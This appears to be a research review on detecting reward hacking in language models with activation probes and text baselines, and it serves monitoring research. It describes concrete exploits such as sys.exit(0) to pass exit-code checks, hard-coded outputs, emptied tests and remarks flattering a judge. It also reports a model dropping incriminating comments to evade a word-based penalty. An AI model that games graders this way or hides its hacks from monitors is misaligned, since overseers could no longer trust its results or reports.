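If new tasks raise the scores of hacks and honest responses by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but more honest responses cross the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds so that their detector would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Resetting the thresholds on prompts from real users brought the rate back to about 5%. On Llama-2, this reduced average recall from 97% to 57%, so much of the original recall depended on thresholds that also produced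 the extra false alarms.

A detector can also rank hacks of a held-out type above most honest responses and still catch none of them. Suppose every hack outscores 92% of the honest responses, and the other 8% outscore every hack. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that allows only 5% false alarms lies above all the hacks' scores, so recall is zero. This can happen at any AUROC up to 0.95. The detector came close to this with Llama-2 on SAA attacks, where its AUROC was 0.942. It caught 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

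Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme case in a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions planted in the data it reads. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

Setting a threshold also takes a minimum amount of honest data. Gao shows that being 95% sure the false-alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 independent honest cases. The calculation for exploit types gives the same number, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases. They also make a false alarm on that task more likely. If each honest attempt has a 5% chance of triggering one, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is about 40%.

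A report on a held-out type should therefore give the AUROC, the recall at the preset threshold, and the false-alarm rate that threshold actually produced.

### Datasets with labeled exploit types

The most direct source of exploit types is djinn, a library of coding problems from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own deliberately flawed verifier, a program that checks solutions. One verifier checks only the exit code, so a solution that calls `sys.exit(0)` passes. Another writes the expected answers to a file that the solution can read. Every problem also has a secure verifier, and a solution counts as a hack if it passes the flawed verifier but fails the secure one. Each flawed verifier is meant to be open to only one kind of exploit, so the hack is labeled with that kind.

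EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an early version with about 750 problems, 13 exploit types for training and 13 for testing. A later version has about 1,200 problems, with 14 types for training and 12 for testing, though EleutherAI excluded two of the 12 from its experiments because most of their problems were poor. An exploit that skips every test has 125 problems, but one that secretly alters the verifier's inputs has only 2, far too few for a useful AUROC.

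The labels in djinn are automatic, and some are wrong. In an early training run, many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy solutions that passed because the verifier tested too little. The later experiments used ten exploit types for testing. Two of them, hard-coding and using up time or other resources, often resulted from poor code rather than deliberate gaming, and EleutherAI excluded them from its main analyses. The problem statements also contain hints about the exploit, which a detector could use as a shortcut. Comparing hacks with honest responses to the same problem removes this shortcut, because both have the same hint.

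School of Reward Hacks, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), consists of short writing and coding tasks whose prompts name a metric that is easy to game. Quan and colleagues count 1,073 rows, 973 of which pair a response that games the metric with a good-faith response to the same prompt, so topic can't separate the two groups. The hacks were elicited from GPT-4o. The dataset has no fixed list of exploit types, but a free-text field describes how each response cheats, and researchers can group these descriptions. Quan and colleagues used keywords to sort them into two categories, gaming the style of the output and gaming the evaluation. A leave-one-type-out test on those categories would have only two rounds, and the detector would learn from a single type in each.

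The Reward Hacking Benchmark has the six categories listed at the start, from reading leaked answers to disrupting the evaluation. Thaman assigns them with fixed rules that check command logs, file access and the agent's output. One run can fall into several categories, and another rule then picks a primary one. To hold out tampering in a leave-one-type-out test, a researcher has to remove every run that involves any tampering from the training data, even if its primary category is something else. Otherwise the detector will train on examples of tampering.

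The mix of exploits in Thaman's categories also varies by model. Overall, skipping required steps accounts for 31% of exploits and reading leaked answers for 24%, but DeepSeek-V3 mostly read leaked answers, while OpenAI's o3 mostly tampered and skipped steps. Holding out tampering would therefore remove many of o3's hacks from the training data, and a low score might reflect the detector's unfamiliarity with o3 as much as with tampering.

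*Terminal Wrench* (2026) has more hacks, from 331 environments, but its categories are even less balanced. The largest, "hollow-implementation", appears in 2,243 runs, and "deceptive-rationalization" appears in 38. The dataset also labels the runs in which agents solved the task legitimately despite their instructions to look for exploits. These runs are useful as honest examples because a detector that only recognizes the instructions will wrongly flag them.

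### Choices that can decide the result

Deciding how finely to divide exploits into types takes some judgment, and a held-out type may have a near-duplicate in the training data. In one of djinn's training types, the verifier skips the tests if the solution contains a comment such as `ALLOW_INSECURE_PASS`. In one of its held-out types, the comment `BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK` has the same effect. A detector could do well on the held-out type by looking for comments about getting around a check.

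Fomin measured how much near-duplicate datasets can affect the result. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests and produce similar activations. The probe correctly classified 71.1% of their prompts when one was held out at a time and 44.6% when both were. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in other data, holding out the whole category changed accuracy by one percentage point or less. It seems sensible to run the test first with single types and then with groups of similar ones. Holding out very broad groups leaves the detector little variety to learn from, so it may fail on the held-out group even if it would have succeeded after training on a wider range of examples.

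All the exploit types in a collection can also share surface cues. EleutherAI warns that its training and test exploits share no types but are still very similar in style, format and genre. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined shortcuts that models learn from SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and found that models trained on most of the other datasets relied on the same shortcuts about as much as a SQuAD-trained model, or more. Testing on a new dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a shortcut will stop working. Running a word-count classifier through the same rounds gives a first idea of how similar the types are on the surface.

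The test should include honest responses that fail, so that it can distinguish a detector of reward hacking from a detector of bad code. Most hacks contain bad code, so if every honest response is correct, a detector of bad code may do well on every held-out type. In *hacktrace*, one family of hacks emptied the tests. Two kinds of detector had AUROCs of only 0.16 and 0.20 on this family, because their training had led them to rank these hacks below honest failures. Another detector reached 0.80. The problems in djinn should produce plenty of honest failures, because EleutherAI kept only problems that DeepSeek-V3, a fairly strong model, could not solve.

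### Holding out examples, tasks, types, models and training stages

Researchers use "held out" for several different tests.

| What is held out | What the test data contains | How a detector could pass without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | New responses to familiar tasks | By recognizing the task or the exploit's wording |
| Tasks | Familiar exploit types on new tasks | By recognizing the exploit's wording |
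| Types | A new exploit type | By using cues that all the types share |
| Models | Hacks written by a new model | By recognizing wording that different models use for the same exploit |
| Training stages | Hacks from earlier or later in training | By using cues that persist through training |

A test that holds out only individual examples is the easiest to pass. When Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on data from all six of their datasets and tested it on different prompts from the same datasets, its AUROC was 0.997.

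Holding out a model is straightforward for a text monitor, which can read any model's responses. An activation probe works only with the model whose activations it was built on. A researcher can have that model read another model's responses, or repeat the whole procedure on a second model, though the results may differ. When Fomin held InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool outputs, out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognized 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B recognized none.

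Hacks can also change during training, even when the exploits stay the same. EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on exploits and searched the reasoning behind the hacks it then produced for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word in 62.5% of 56 hacks at an early stage, but in only 16.7% of 192 hacks at a later stage. A detector built from the later hacks might rely on this vocabulary and miss many of the earlier ones.

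Holding out a whole dataset usually changes several of these things at once. When Quan and colleagues held out School of Reward Hacks, the detector faced new exploits, new kinds of tasks, and responses written by GPT-4o, whereas other models had written most of the training data. Any of these changes could explain the AUROC of 0.729. Isolating the effect of exploit type requires hacks from one model, on one kind of task, collected in one way. But such hacks are also likely to share more surface cues, so a detector could more easily score high on the held-out type without recognizing the concept.

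## How can the effect of wording be separated from the effect of hacking?

Testing a detector on a new exploit type doesn't fully rule out the effect of wording, because different types of exploit can come with the same words. An agent that hard-codes answers and an agent that edits a test may both write "just make the tests pass". A detector that has learned this phrase will catch both, even if it was trained on only one of the two types. The phrase is a lexical confound, meaning wording that occurs more often in one class than in the other and that a detector can use as a shortcut. To measure how much a detector depends on such wording, researchers can compare it with a classifier that uses only the words, or they can change the words without changing the hack.

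### Running a word counter on the same data

A simple control is to train a classifier on how often each word appears in the detector's training responses, then test it on the same held-out responses as the detector. An even simpler version uses only the length of each response.

The researchers behind *hacktrace* ran several such baselines on coding problems that none of the detectors had seen. Their word counter also counted pairs of neighboring words and gave rare ones more weight. Another baseline used 22 hand-picked features of the final files, such as whether the expected outputs of the visible tests appear in the solution. The AUROCs compare only responses to the same problem:

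| What the detector reads | Model can edit the tests | Model cannot edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the last turn | 0.216 | 0.577 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| 22 features of the code and tests | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The AUROC of 0.216 for length means that hacks tended to be shorter than honest work, probably because many of them emptied the test file and contained no solution. A detector that flagged short responses would have an AUROC of 0.784. The word counter's AUROC is close to the activation detector's in both columns, so most of the activation detector's AUROC is not evidence that it recognizes anything beyond vocabulary.

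The gap widened in a harder comparison, limited to runs that passed the tests and had either edited them or been able to. The word counter's AUROC fell to 0.703, while two activation detectors scored 0.906 and 0.953. These figures are rough because, among these runs, only 17 problems had both hacks and honest work.

A probe and a word counter can reach the same score in different ways, so matching scores do not prove that the probe uses words. A probe that beats the word counter may still not recognize the concept, because it may use synonyms, word order or layout, which a word counter ignores. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports word-count AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher. The paper concludes that the probes must capture at least a little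 structure that cannot be recovered from the text alone. This conclusion is too strong, because a model computes its activations from text, and a better text classifier than a word counter might recover the same structure.

A word counter's performance also depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and jailbreaks, which have distinctive vocabularies. For sentiment, they gave 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that reads activations, because word counts can make praise such as "not bad" look negative. Reward hacking should be more like sentiment, since it depends on how an action relates to a task. But the particular hacks that researchers have collected may still be easy to spot by their vocabulary.

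### A hack that is too easy to be informative

A small experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, tests a case where the simple check is perfect. The model was rewarded for correctly working out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. The experimenter planted a bug in the grader so that it also accepted the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never found this exploit, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce it. The experimenter then printed the wrong number in the prompt as a "previous attempt", added an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

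A linear probe on the trained model's activations separated hacked from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998. With shuffled labels, it scored 0.54, so the activations did differ between the two kinds of answer. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack without any access to the model's internals. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because turning minus signs into plus signs makes the result larger. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored only 0.565, so it gave no useful early warning either.

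The probe might have learned to detect large answers, answers that match the hint, or rewards collected without doing the sum. All three rules give nearly the same ranking on these data. Separating them would require cases where they disagree, such as sums without minus signs. In those cases the hint is the right answer, so a model that does the arithmetic correctly matches the hint without hacking.

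The experimenter also tried to produce a hack that was harder to spot by requiring at least four lines of working before the answer. The grader did not check the working, so the model could have made some up and then copied the hint. It almost never did, and its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This is weak evidence about what larger models would do, because the experiment used one small model on one artificial task and ran each version only once.

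*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews research on monitoring and also finds that access to a model's internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already reveals the answer. It describes a better way to measure a probe's worth, by how much a monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores. A probe cannot improve a monitor that already has a perfect string comparison. In *hacktrace*, by contrast, adding activation detectors to the 22 features raised recall from 75% to 99% at a 1% false-alarm rate. This gain measures how useful the activations are, but it might still come from surface cues that the 22 features left out.

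### Matching the pairs

A matched pair is a hacked and an honest response to the same task, kept alike in everything else, so a detector cannot tell them apart by topic, or by length if the matching is good. Many datasets don't have such pairs. When a source had no honest counterpart for a hack, Quan and colleagues used an honest response from the same task or dataset where they could, and they acknowledge that the two responses may then differ in style.

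The largest effort to match pairs closely is RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories introduced in *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026). For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length, structure and level of formality. Three law students then reviewed the pairs. The rewritten answers average 1.01 times as many words as the originals. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, LLMBar, and *HARVE* gives no length ratios for them.

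They used the pairs to test reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. A reward model that prefers the flawed answer can be hacked in that way, so the benchmark measures vulnerability to hacking and not the ability to detect it. On the 967 pairs set aside for testing, eight reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The averages conceal large differences between subcategories:

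| Subcategory | What the flawed answer does | Good answer preferred, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented court cases | 34% to 98% |
| Missing elements | Leaves out part of a legal test | 46% to 79% |
| Burden inversion | Swaps who has to prove the claim | 87% to 100% |
| Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" | 21% to 77% |
| Neighbor drift | Answers a similar but different question | 45% to 90% |
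| Subtle errors | Contains natural mistakes in polished prose | 88% to 95% |

A hacking detector could be tested on the same pairs by counting how often it gives the flawed answer the higher score. Some subcategories would provide a stronger test than others. Hedge stripping barely changes the length, but a word counter could identify the flawed answer by its lack of "likely" and "generally". In one published pair, only the flawed answer has citations, to a court case and a statute. Burden inversion is a better test, since swapping the two parties should leave the word counts nearly unchanged.

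Pairs can also be well matched on average but poorly matched within a subcategory. In a sample of 18 pairs with made-up sources, the flawed answers were about 44 tokens longer on average, and only one pair differed by five tokens or fewer. Because GPT-5-mini wrote every flawed answer in the legal part, a detector trained on those pairs could learn to recognize GPT-5-mini's rewriting style. This shortcut would be less useful if GPT-5-mini also rewrote the good answers without adding a flaw.

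Liu and colleagues also measured how much style remains in directions built from their pairs. For each reward model, they averaged the difference in activations between flawed and good answers, using only pairs where the model had preferred the flawed one. They then built a style direction from the difference between the longest and shortest quarters of other good answers. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, so they overlapped considerably despite the matching.

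The flaw directions contained more than general style, however. When the researchers made the reward models insensitive to the style direction alone, preference for good answers in the weakest subcategories fell by 0.8 percentage points on average. Removing only the part of the flaw directions that remained after subtracting style raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7. The flaw directions could still contain specific vocabulary, such as a missing "likely", which a comparison of long and short answers would not pick up.

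Some pairs differ only in the words that indicate the label. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, where one prompt mentions a test or benchmark and the other reads like a user's request. The paper argues that this matching makes the probe unlikely to capture unrelated features. But the probe could still respond to words like "benchmark", and a hacking detector built from prompts containing "cheat" and "be honest" would have the same weakness.

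It is possible to build pairs that a word counter cannot separate at all, by keeping the action fixed and changing the task. Take these two requests:

- Change the expected answer in the second test and leave the first test alone.
- Change the expected answer in the first test and leave the second test alone.

Wording can be controlled for by pairing two requests that contain the same words, each the same number of times, but allow the agent to edit different tests. Suppose one request allows edits only to the first test and the other only to the second. If the agent edits the second test to get a buggy function to pass, that is a hack under the first request but follows the other. If the agent instead edits the first test in half of the pairs, neither the request alone nor the edit alone predicts the label. Any classifier that adds a score for the request to a score for the edit then has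 an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and a linear probe can do better only if the model's activations already combine the two. However, these pairs cover only one type of exploit, and a detector could pass by recognizing disobedience in general.

### Taking out the telltale words

Another control removes the talk of cheating from existing hacks and scores them again. For example, the comment "return the hardcoded expected outputs" becomes "return the result", and the code stays the same. If the score drops sharply, the detector depended on the comment. If the score stays high, the detector doesn't need those particular words, though it may still rely on others that the editor missed.

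The rewriting itself can leave traces. Devbunova rewrote user requests as benchmark questions to test probes for evaluation awareness, and found that the rewriting model sometimes filled in answers by accident. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests with these answers in place, and 94% to 95% without them. The accidental answers had hidden much of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. Rewriting the honest responses too therefore seems wise, so that traces of the rewriting appear in both classes.

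Removing text can also remove real evidence of hacking. When Quan and colleagues deleted the reasoning from transcripts, one text monitor improved and another got worse. Activation probes have a further problem because the model has to read the edited text afresh, and its activations may differ from those it had while writing the original.

One way to avoid rewriting hacks is to select ones that never contained the telltale words. In *hacktrace*, 93% of the cheating solutions named the shortcut in a comment when the model could not edit the tests, so a detector could have relied almost entirely on comments. A later dataset contained 3,463 solutions that passed the visible tests, written by the model under nine training setups. An activation detector had an AUROC of 0.989 on the full dataset and 0.980 on the 2,132 solutions that contained none of a list of words such as "hardcode", "expected",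 "test case" and "cheat".

This is good evidence that the detector did not need those words, but weaker evidence that it recognized reward hacking, because hard-coded solutions have other visible traits. A classifier with only seven features had an AUROC of 0.96 on another set of solutions, in which the hacks were mostly free of comments. Its features include how many of the expected outputs appear in the code, which does not help detect an early exit.

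### Crossing words with hacks

Removing words from hacks tests whether a detector misses hacks, but testing for false alarms requires honest texts that discuss cheating. For example, an agent might write a proper solution after pointing out that `sys.exit(0)` would skip the tests, or report a bug in the grader without exploiting it. Wang and colleagues ran the equivalent check on probes for harmful requests, and the probes wrongly flagged many harmless questions that contained alarming words. A detector that passes this check does not simply react to talk of cheating, but it may pass because it flags very little or has learned phrases that honest agents use, such as "I will not".

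The opposite check is to test the detector on hacks described in neutral words. In Thaman's example, an agent submits an empty model file and explains it as a way to save time. A detector that catches such hacks does not need incriminating language, but it may be flagging anything unusual, including honest work. The two checks are most informative when used together and alongside the ordinary cases, which are hacks described in cheating words and honest work described in neutral words.

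The scores in this table are invented. They are a detector's mean scores for the four combinations.

| | Cheating words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.1 |

To find the effect of hacking, compare hacks with honest work in the same kind of words, and average the two differences:

effect of hacking = [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.3 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.15

To find the effect of the words, compare cheating words with neutral words for the same kind of behavior:

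effect of words = [(0.9 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.1)] / 2 = 0.65

Changing the words therefore changes the score more than four times as much as changing the behavior. An ordinary test set would not show this. If all its hacks use cheating words and all its honest responses use neutral ones, the mean scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the detector appears to work well. The gap of 0.8 is the sum of the two effects. If instead the hacks use neutral words and the honest responses discuss cheating, the detector would usually score honest responses above hacks, and the gap is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, the effect of hacking minus the effect of words.

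The size of these effects depends partly on the scale. If we convert each mean score back into the weighted sum from which a logistic probe computes it, the effects are about 1.1 for hacking and 3.3 for wording, so wording has about three times the effect. The conclusion is the same, but the exact ratio is not very meaningful.

Means also don't show how much the scores vary. Among responses with cheating words, hacks average only 0.1 more than honest work. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the AUROC is nearly 1.0, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 0.76. Reporting the AUROC separately for each kind of wording is therefore useful. A high AUROC in both columns would show that the detector responds to hacking, but the detector could still be hard to use, because any threshold low enough to catch the typical neutrally worded hack, at 0.3, would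 also flag the typical honest discussion of cheating, at 0.8.

Devbunova's experiment on evaluation awareness used this design but varied format instead of wording. By the same calculation, format had an effect of 97 percentage points on the ordinary probe, and actually being a test had an effect of 2. For a probe trained on all four combinations of format and test status, the effects were 3 and 96, although that probe may have learned to recognize the datasets.

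A simpler design tests only the misleading combinations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such cases to test probes that classify which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was fully correct 94% of the time and a word counter 83% of the time. On requests with misleading words, the probe's accuracy was 60% and the word counter's was 39%. The probe's large drop suggests that it relied partly on wording, but its wider lead over the word counter suggests that it also used something else. Intermediate results like these fit a detector that mixes the concept with surface cues.

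### When wording is fair evidence

One objection to all these controls is that words can be legitimate evidence. If an agent writes that it will return the expected outputs without solving the problem, a human reviewer would take that as a confession, and a detector that ignored it would miss easy cases. On this view, removing the incriminating words makes the test unfair, since real transcripts often contain them.

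The objection is right about known exploits, at least as long as models keep describing them in the same way. If models label nearly every hard-coded solution as such in a comment, searching the comments is accurate and takes little compute. For new types of exploit, searching for those words works only if models still use them. The word "hardcoded" describes one exploit and probably won't appear with an early exit. A phrase like "get around the check" fits many exploits, so it is more likely to carry over.

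Researchers can measure this by running the leave-one-type-out test on the word counter. If the word counter fails on a held-out type and the full detector succeeds, the detector must be using something more general than the known vocabulary. The test measures persistence only among exploits already collected, and the models that wrote them had no particular reason to avoid incriminating words.

*hacktrace* also describes training the coding model with a penalty proportional to the word counter's score, which gave the model an incentive to avoid the counted words. The penalty worked fairly well at first, when about 6% of the solutions that passed the tests during training were hacks, but that share later rose to 46%. By then the model mostly left out the comments, and the word counter scored 339 of 344 hacks below 0.5. Its AUROC on the model's own solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, while an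 activation detector not used in the training flagged 96% of the hacks. Most of these hacks came from a few training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that the wording can disappear while the exploit stays the same.

When the penalty was based on the 22 features of the code and tests, the model did not learn to evade it in the same number of training steps, and only 1.2% of its passing solutions to new problems were hacks. Some of these features are harder to remove than a comment, because a program that prints memorized answers usually has to contain them. They are better evidence of hard-coding than the word "hardcoded", and they should remain useful if the model describes its work differently. But they are specific to one way of cheating. A solution that exits before the tests run, for example, need not contain any memorized answers.

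## Do activation-based detectors recognize exploit types they were not built from?

Some activation-based detectors recognize exploit types they were not built from, at least when the new exploits look strange in much the same way as the old ones. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) run the most direct test in an appendix to *U-Space*, a paper about how language models represent uncertainty. They apply their method to reward hacking, leaving out one exploit type at a time. They get high AUROCs on the left-out types but do not believe they have found a detector of the intent to cheat.

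### Thirty-three ways to cheat

The test uses 100 pairs of hacked and honest responses from School of Reward Hacks, all from language tasks. In one task, a language model judge rates how clearly a response explains a complex concept. The hacked response describes photosynthesis in dense technical prose and then tells the judge that it deserves a high clarity score. The honest response explains photosynthesis simply. The pairs cover 33 exploit types, including keyword stuffing, padded lists, made-up citations and remarks addressed to the judge.

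Braun and colleagues built their detector in five steps:

1. Feed each finished response to a model as if the model had written it, and record the activations at the token that ends its turn.
2. Compute the difference-in-means direction d between the hacked and the honest responses.
3. Decode d into words with a tool called the J-lens.
4. Turn the fifteen highest-scoring words back into directions, average them, and subtract a direction for ordinary English, built from the 1,000 most common words in a standard collection of texts.
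5. Score new responses by how closely their activations line up with the resulting axis.

The J-lens estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the words the model is inclined to produce. It does this by averaging the effect over many texts, which gives every word w a fixed direction g_w in activation space. Leaving aside some rescaling, steps 3 and 4 are then

score of word w = g_w · d

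axis = average of g_w over the fifteen top words − average of g_w over common words

The same word directions appear in both formulas, so the axis is a rough approximation of d built from the directions of fifteen words. It should mostly exclude features of d that those words don't express, such as a formatting habit.

The words differ by model. Google's Gemma 4 gives "ironically", "bizarre" and "absurd", while Magistral Small, from the French company Mistral, gives "joke", "fake" and "parody". Qwen3.5 gives "grotesque", "supposedly" and "sinister", and some words that don't seem to mean much here, such as "final" and "any". None of the three lists includes words about cheating, scores or judges.

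To test new exploit types, the researchers removed every pair of one type, decoded a new set of fifteen words from the remaining pairs, built a new axis, and scored the removed pairs. They chose in advance to read the activations two thirds of the way through each model, so they could not pick the best-performing layer afterward.

| Model | AUROC on 30 held-out pairs | AUROC on held-out types | AUROC of length alone, same test |
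|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.919 | 0.928 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.926 | 0.969 | 0.607 |
| Magistral Small 1.1 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.593 |

Holding out an exploit type doesn't seem to lower AUROC. However, the difference between the two AUROC columns does not measure a generalization gap, because the columns use different test pairs. The axes for the 30 held-out pairs also came from only 70 pairs, while those for held-out types came from about 97.

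Each type has only about three pairs, and each round still builds the axis from 32 other types, some of which are probably similar to the one left out. For example, stuffing a text with keywords is not very different from stuffing it with flattering adjectives. Removing whole families of exploits would be a harder test. All the pairs also come from one dataset, so the test is easier than holding out School of Reward Hacks entirely, as Quan and colleagues did with a text-based detector.

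### What the axis responds to

The axis is best at detecting remarks addressed to the judge, piles of adjectives and strings of jargon, and worst at detecting excess politeness and plausible made-up citations. Braun and colleagues conclude that it is "blind to exactly the cheats that do not look strange". They give no AUROC for individual types, so we don't know how poorly the axis detects the hardest ones.

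They also point out that the model never chose to cheat. It processed text that GPT-4o had written on request, and its activations may reflect only what a reader would notice about that text. An agent quietly editing a test could have quite different activations from one reading a transcript of the edit, and this experiment tested only reading.

This is roughly what we would expect from a detector that has learned to respond to suspicious-looking work in general. Such a detector should also flag honest work that looks odd, but the experiment did not include any. One check would be to score a parody that a user had asked for, since the axis for Magistral Small is built partly from the "parody" direction.

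The results count against the idea that the detector only matches words it has seen. A model can represent a response as absurd even if it doesn't contain the word "absurd." But hacks of different types may share vocabulary, such as superlatives, and length is the only baseline the appendix compares with the axis. We can't tell how much of the 0.91 to 0.97 performance requires activations until someone tests a detector based on counts of individual words on the same 33 rounds.

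### A direction from coding hacks

A direction built from a very different kind of hack also decodes into words about pretense. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studies 103 long transcripts in which Qwen3.5-27B worked on coding tasks with faulty tests. The model could pass these tests only by hacking, and it did so in 42 transcripts. A language model labeled the sentences in which Qwen moved toward a hack and those in which it explicitly declined to.

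For each kind of sentence, Meek and colleagues averaged the activations and subtracted the average for the rest of the same transcript. This gave a hacking direction v_h and a declining direction v_d, with a cosine similarity of 0.35. They scaled both to length 1 and subtracted one from the other:

u = v_h − v_d (then rescaled to length 1)

Subtracting v_d from v_h removes the part that the two directions share. That part points along v_h + v_d, and (v_h − v_d) · (v_h + v_d) = 1 − 1 = 0 when both directions have length 1, so u is at right angles to it. This helps control for wording, because a model that declines to hack usually talks about hacking too. Sentences about hacking and sentences about declining to hack also both tend to come just before the model acts, so the subtraction should remove some of the signal that it is about to act.

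The J-lens decodes u into words such as "disguised" and "trick". These words resemble the "supposedly" and "ostensibly" that Braun and colleagues found in the same model, but have little in common with "grotesque". Similar words don't show that the directions are the same. Scoring the School of Reward Hacks pairs with the coding direction, and the coding transcripts with the other direction, would be more informative.

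Meek and colleagues tested whether u carries over by using it to change the model's behavior. One of their methods caps the activations along u by subtracting any excess when the projection u · h is above a threshold. Although u came only from coding, intervening with it also reduced hacking on 309 language tasks from School of Reward Hacks.

This is evidence that the direction affects several kinds of hacking, but a direction can change behavior without being a good detector. The opposite end of u decodes into words such as "confirm" and "correct", so steering away from hacking might make the model more careful in general. The direction's effects also aren't limited to hacking, since protagonists lied more often when the researchers added it while the model wrote short stories.

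The language tasks had a different distribution of activations, so the researchers set aside another 91 tasks to choose new thresholds. A monitor would probably need new thresholds too, which is a practical problem.

### When the exploits have less in common

Other detectors do much worse when the exploits are less alike. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied three exploit types: sycophancy, needlessly long answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. They trained their detector, a small neural network that reads a reward model's activations, on one type at a time and tested it on the others.

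The detector trained on long answers had an AUROC of 0.79 on new long answers, 0.75 on sycophancy and 0.55 on code gaming. The one trained on sycophancy scored 0.58 on code gaming, while one trained on code gaming scored 0.84. The activations therefore contained information that helps identify code gaming, but the detectors trained on long answers or sycophancy did not learn to use it.

This test is harder than leaving one type out, because the detector is trained on a single type and cannot learn what varies between types. Training on two types and testing on the third might give better results. Still, the results differ sharply from those of the 33-type test. Sycophancy and padding both make prose more appealing to a reward model, unlike code gaming.

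The labels in the training data also coincide with who wrote each response. The honest examples are the preferred responses in existing datasets, while the hacked examples come from a model that Beigi and colleagues trained to exploit the reward model. The prompts for both classes come from the same source, so the detector can't use topic to separate them, but it could still learn to recognize the hacking model's style. This might explain some of the transfer between sycophancy and length.

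They did convincingly rule out another shortcut. To select hacked examples, they had favored responses whose activations pointed away from the direction that separates preferred from rejected answers to the same prompt. A detector could have learned that direction instead of learning to recognize hacking. So they built a test set with the association reversed, in which honest responses pointed away from that direction and hacks pointed toward it. A probe that used only this direction fell from an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.43. The full detector fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so it must have relied mostly on something else.

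Hacking behavior carried over between types more readily than detection did. A model trained only to game code became sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2%. This increase may mean that the two behaviors share an internal cause, but that cause would be in the model that wrote the response. This detector could not detect it directly, because it uses the activations of the reward model, which processes only the finished response.

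### Detectors built without any hacks

If the concept is general enough, a detector might learn it from related misbehavior, without any examples of reward hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built probes for Qwen3-4B from public data on related behaviors and tested them on hacks in three training environments. They also built probes from the hacks themselves:

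| Hack | AUROC, probe built from the same hack | AUROC, probe built from related data | Related data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the tests in coding tasks | 0.98 | 0.84 | Deception, including sycophancy and deliberate underperformance |
| Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | 0.91 | 0.65 | Sycophancy that a system prompt asked for |
| Adding made-up facts to a biography | 0.92 | 0.68 | Hallucinated facts |

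The differences only approximate the generalization gap, because the two probes in each row had different test sets. The probe built from biography hacks had only 93 test responses. The scores for the probes built from the hacks are also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest test AUROC.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on test overwriting, well above chance, even though it had no coding hacks to learn from. It would still be a weak monitor. At a threshold that flagged 0.8% of honest responses, it caught 13% of the hacks, and at one that flagged 9.6%, it caught 51%.

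The medical chat result suggests that changes other than a new exploit type can also hinder detection. The training data and the test both involved sycophancy, but the AUROC was only 0.65, lower than a deception probe's score on test overwriting. The test differed from the training data in its prompts, its subject and the way the behavior was produced. Responses that share a label such as "sycophancy" can have little in common in their activations.

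Wong and colleagues also dropped several datasets from the deception mixture because probes trained on the rest did very badly on them, and including them made the probe worse. This is a sensible way to build a better probe, but it means the 0.84 comes from a selected mixture. Simple logistic probes that read the last token, or an average over all tokens, were also highly sensitive to length, so the team switched to a more robust probe that learns which tokens to weight.

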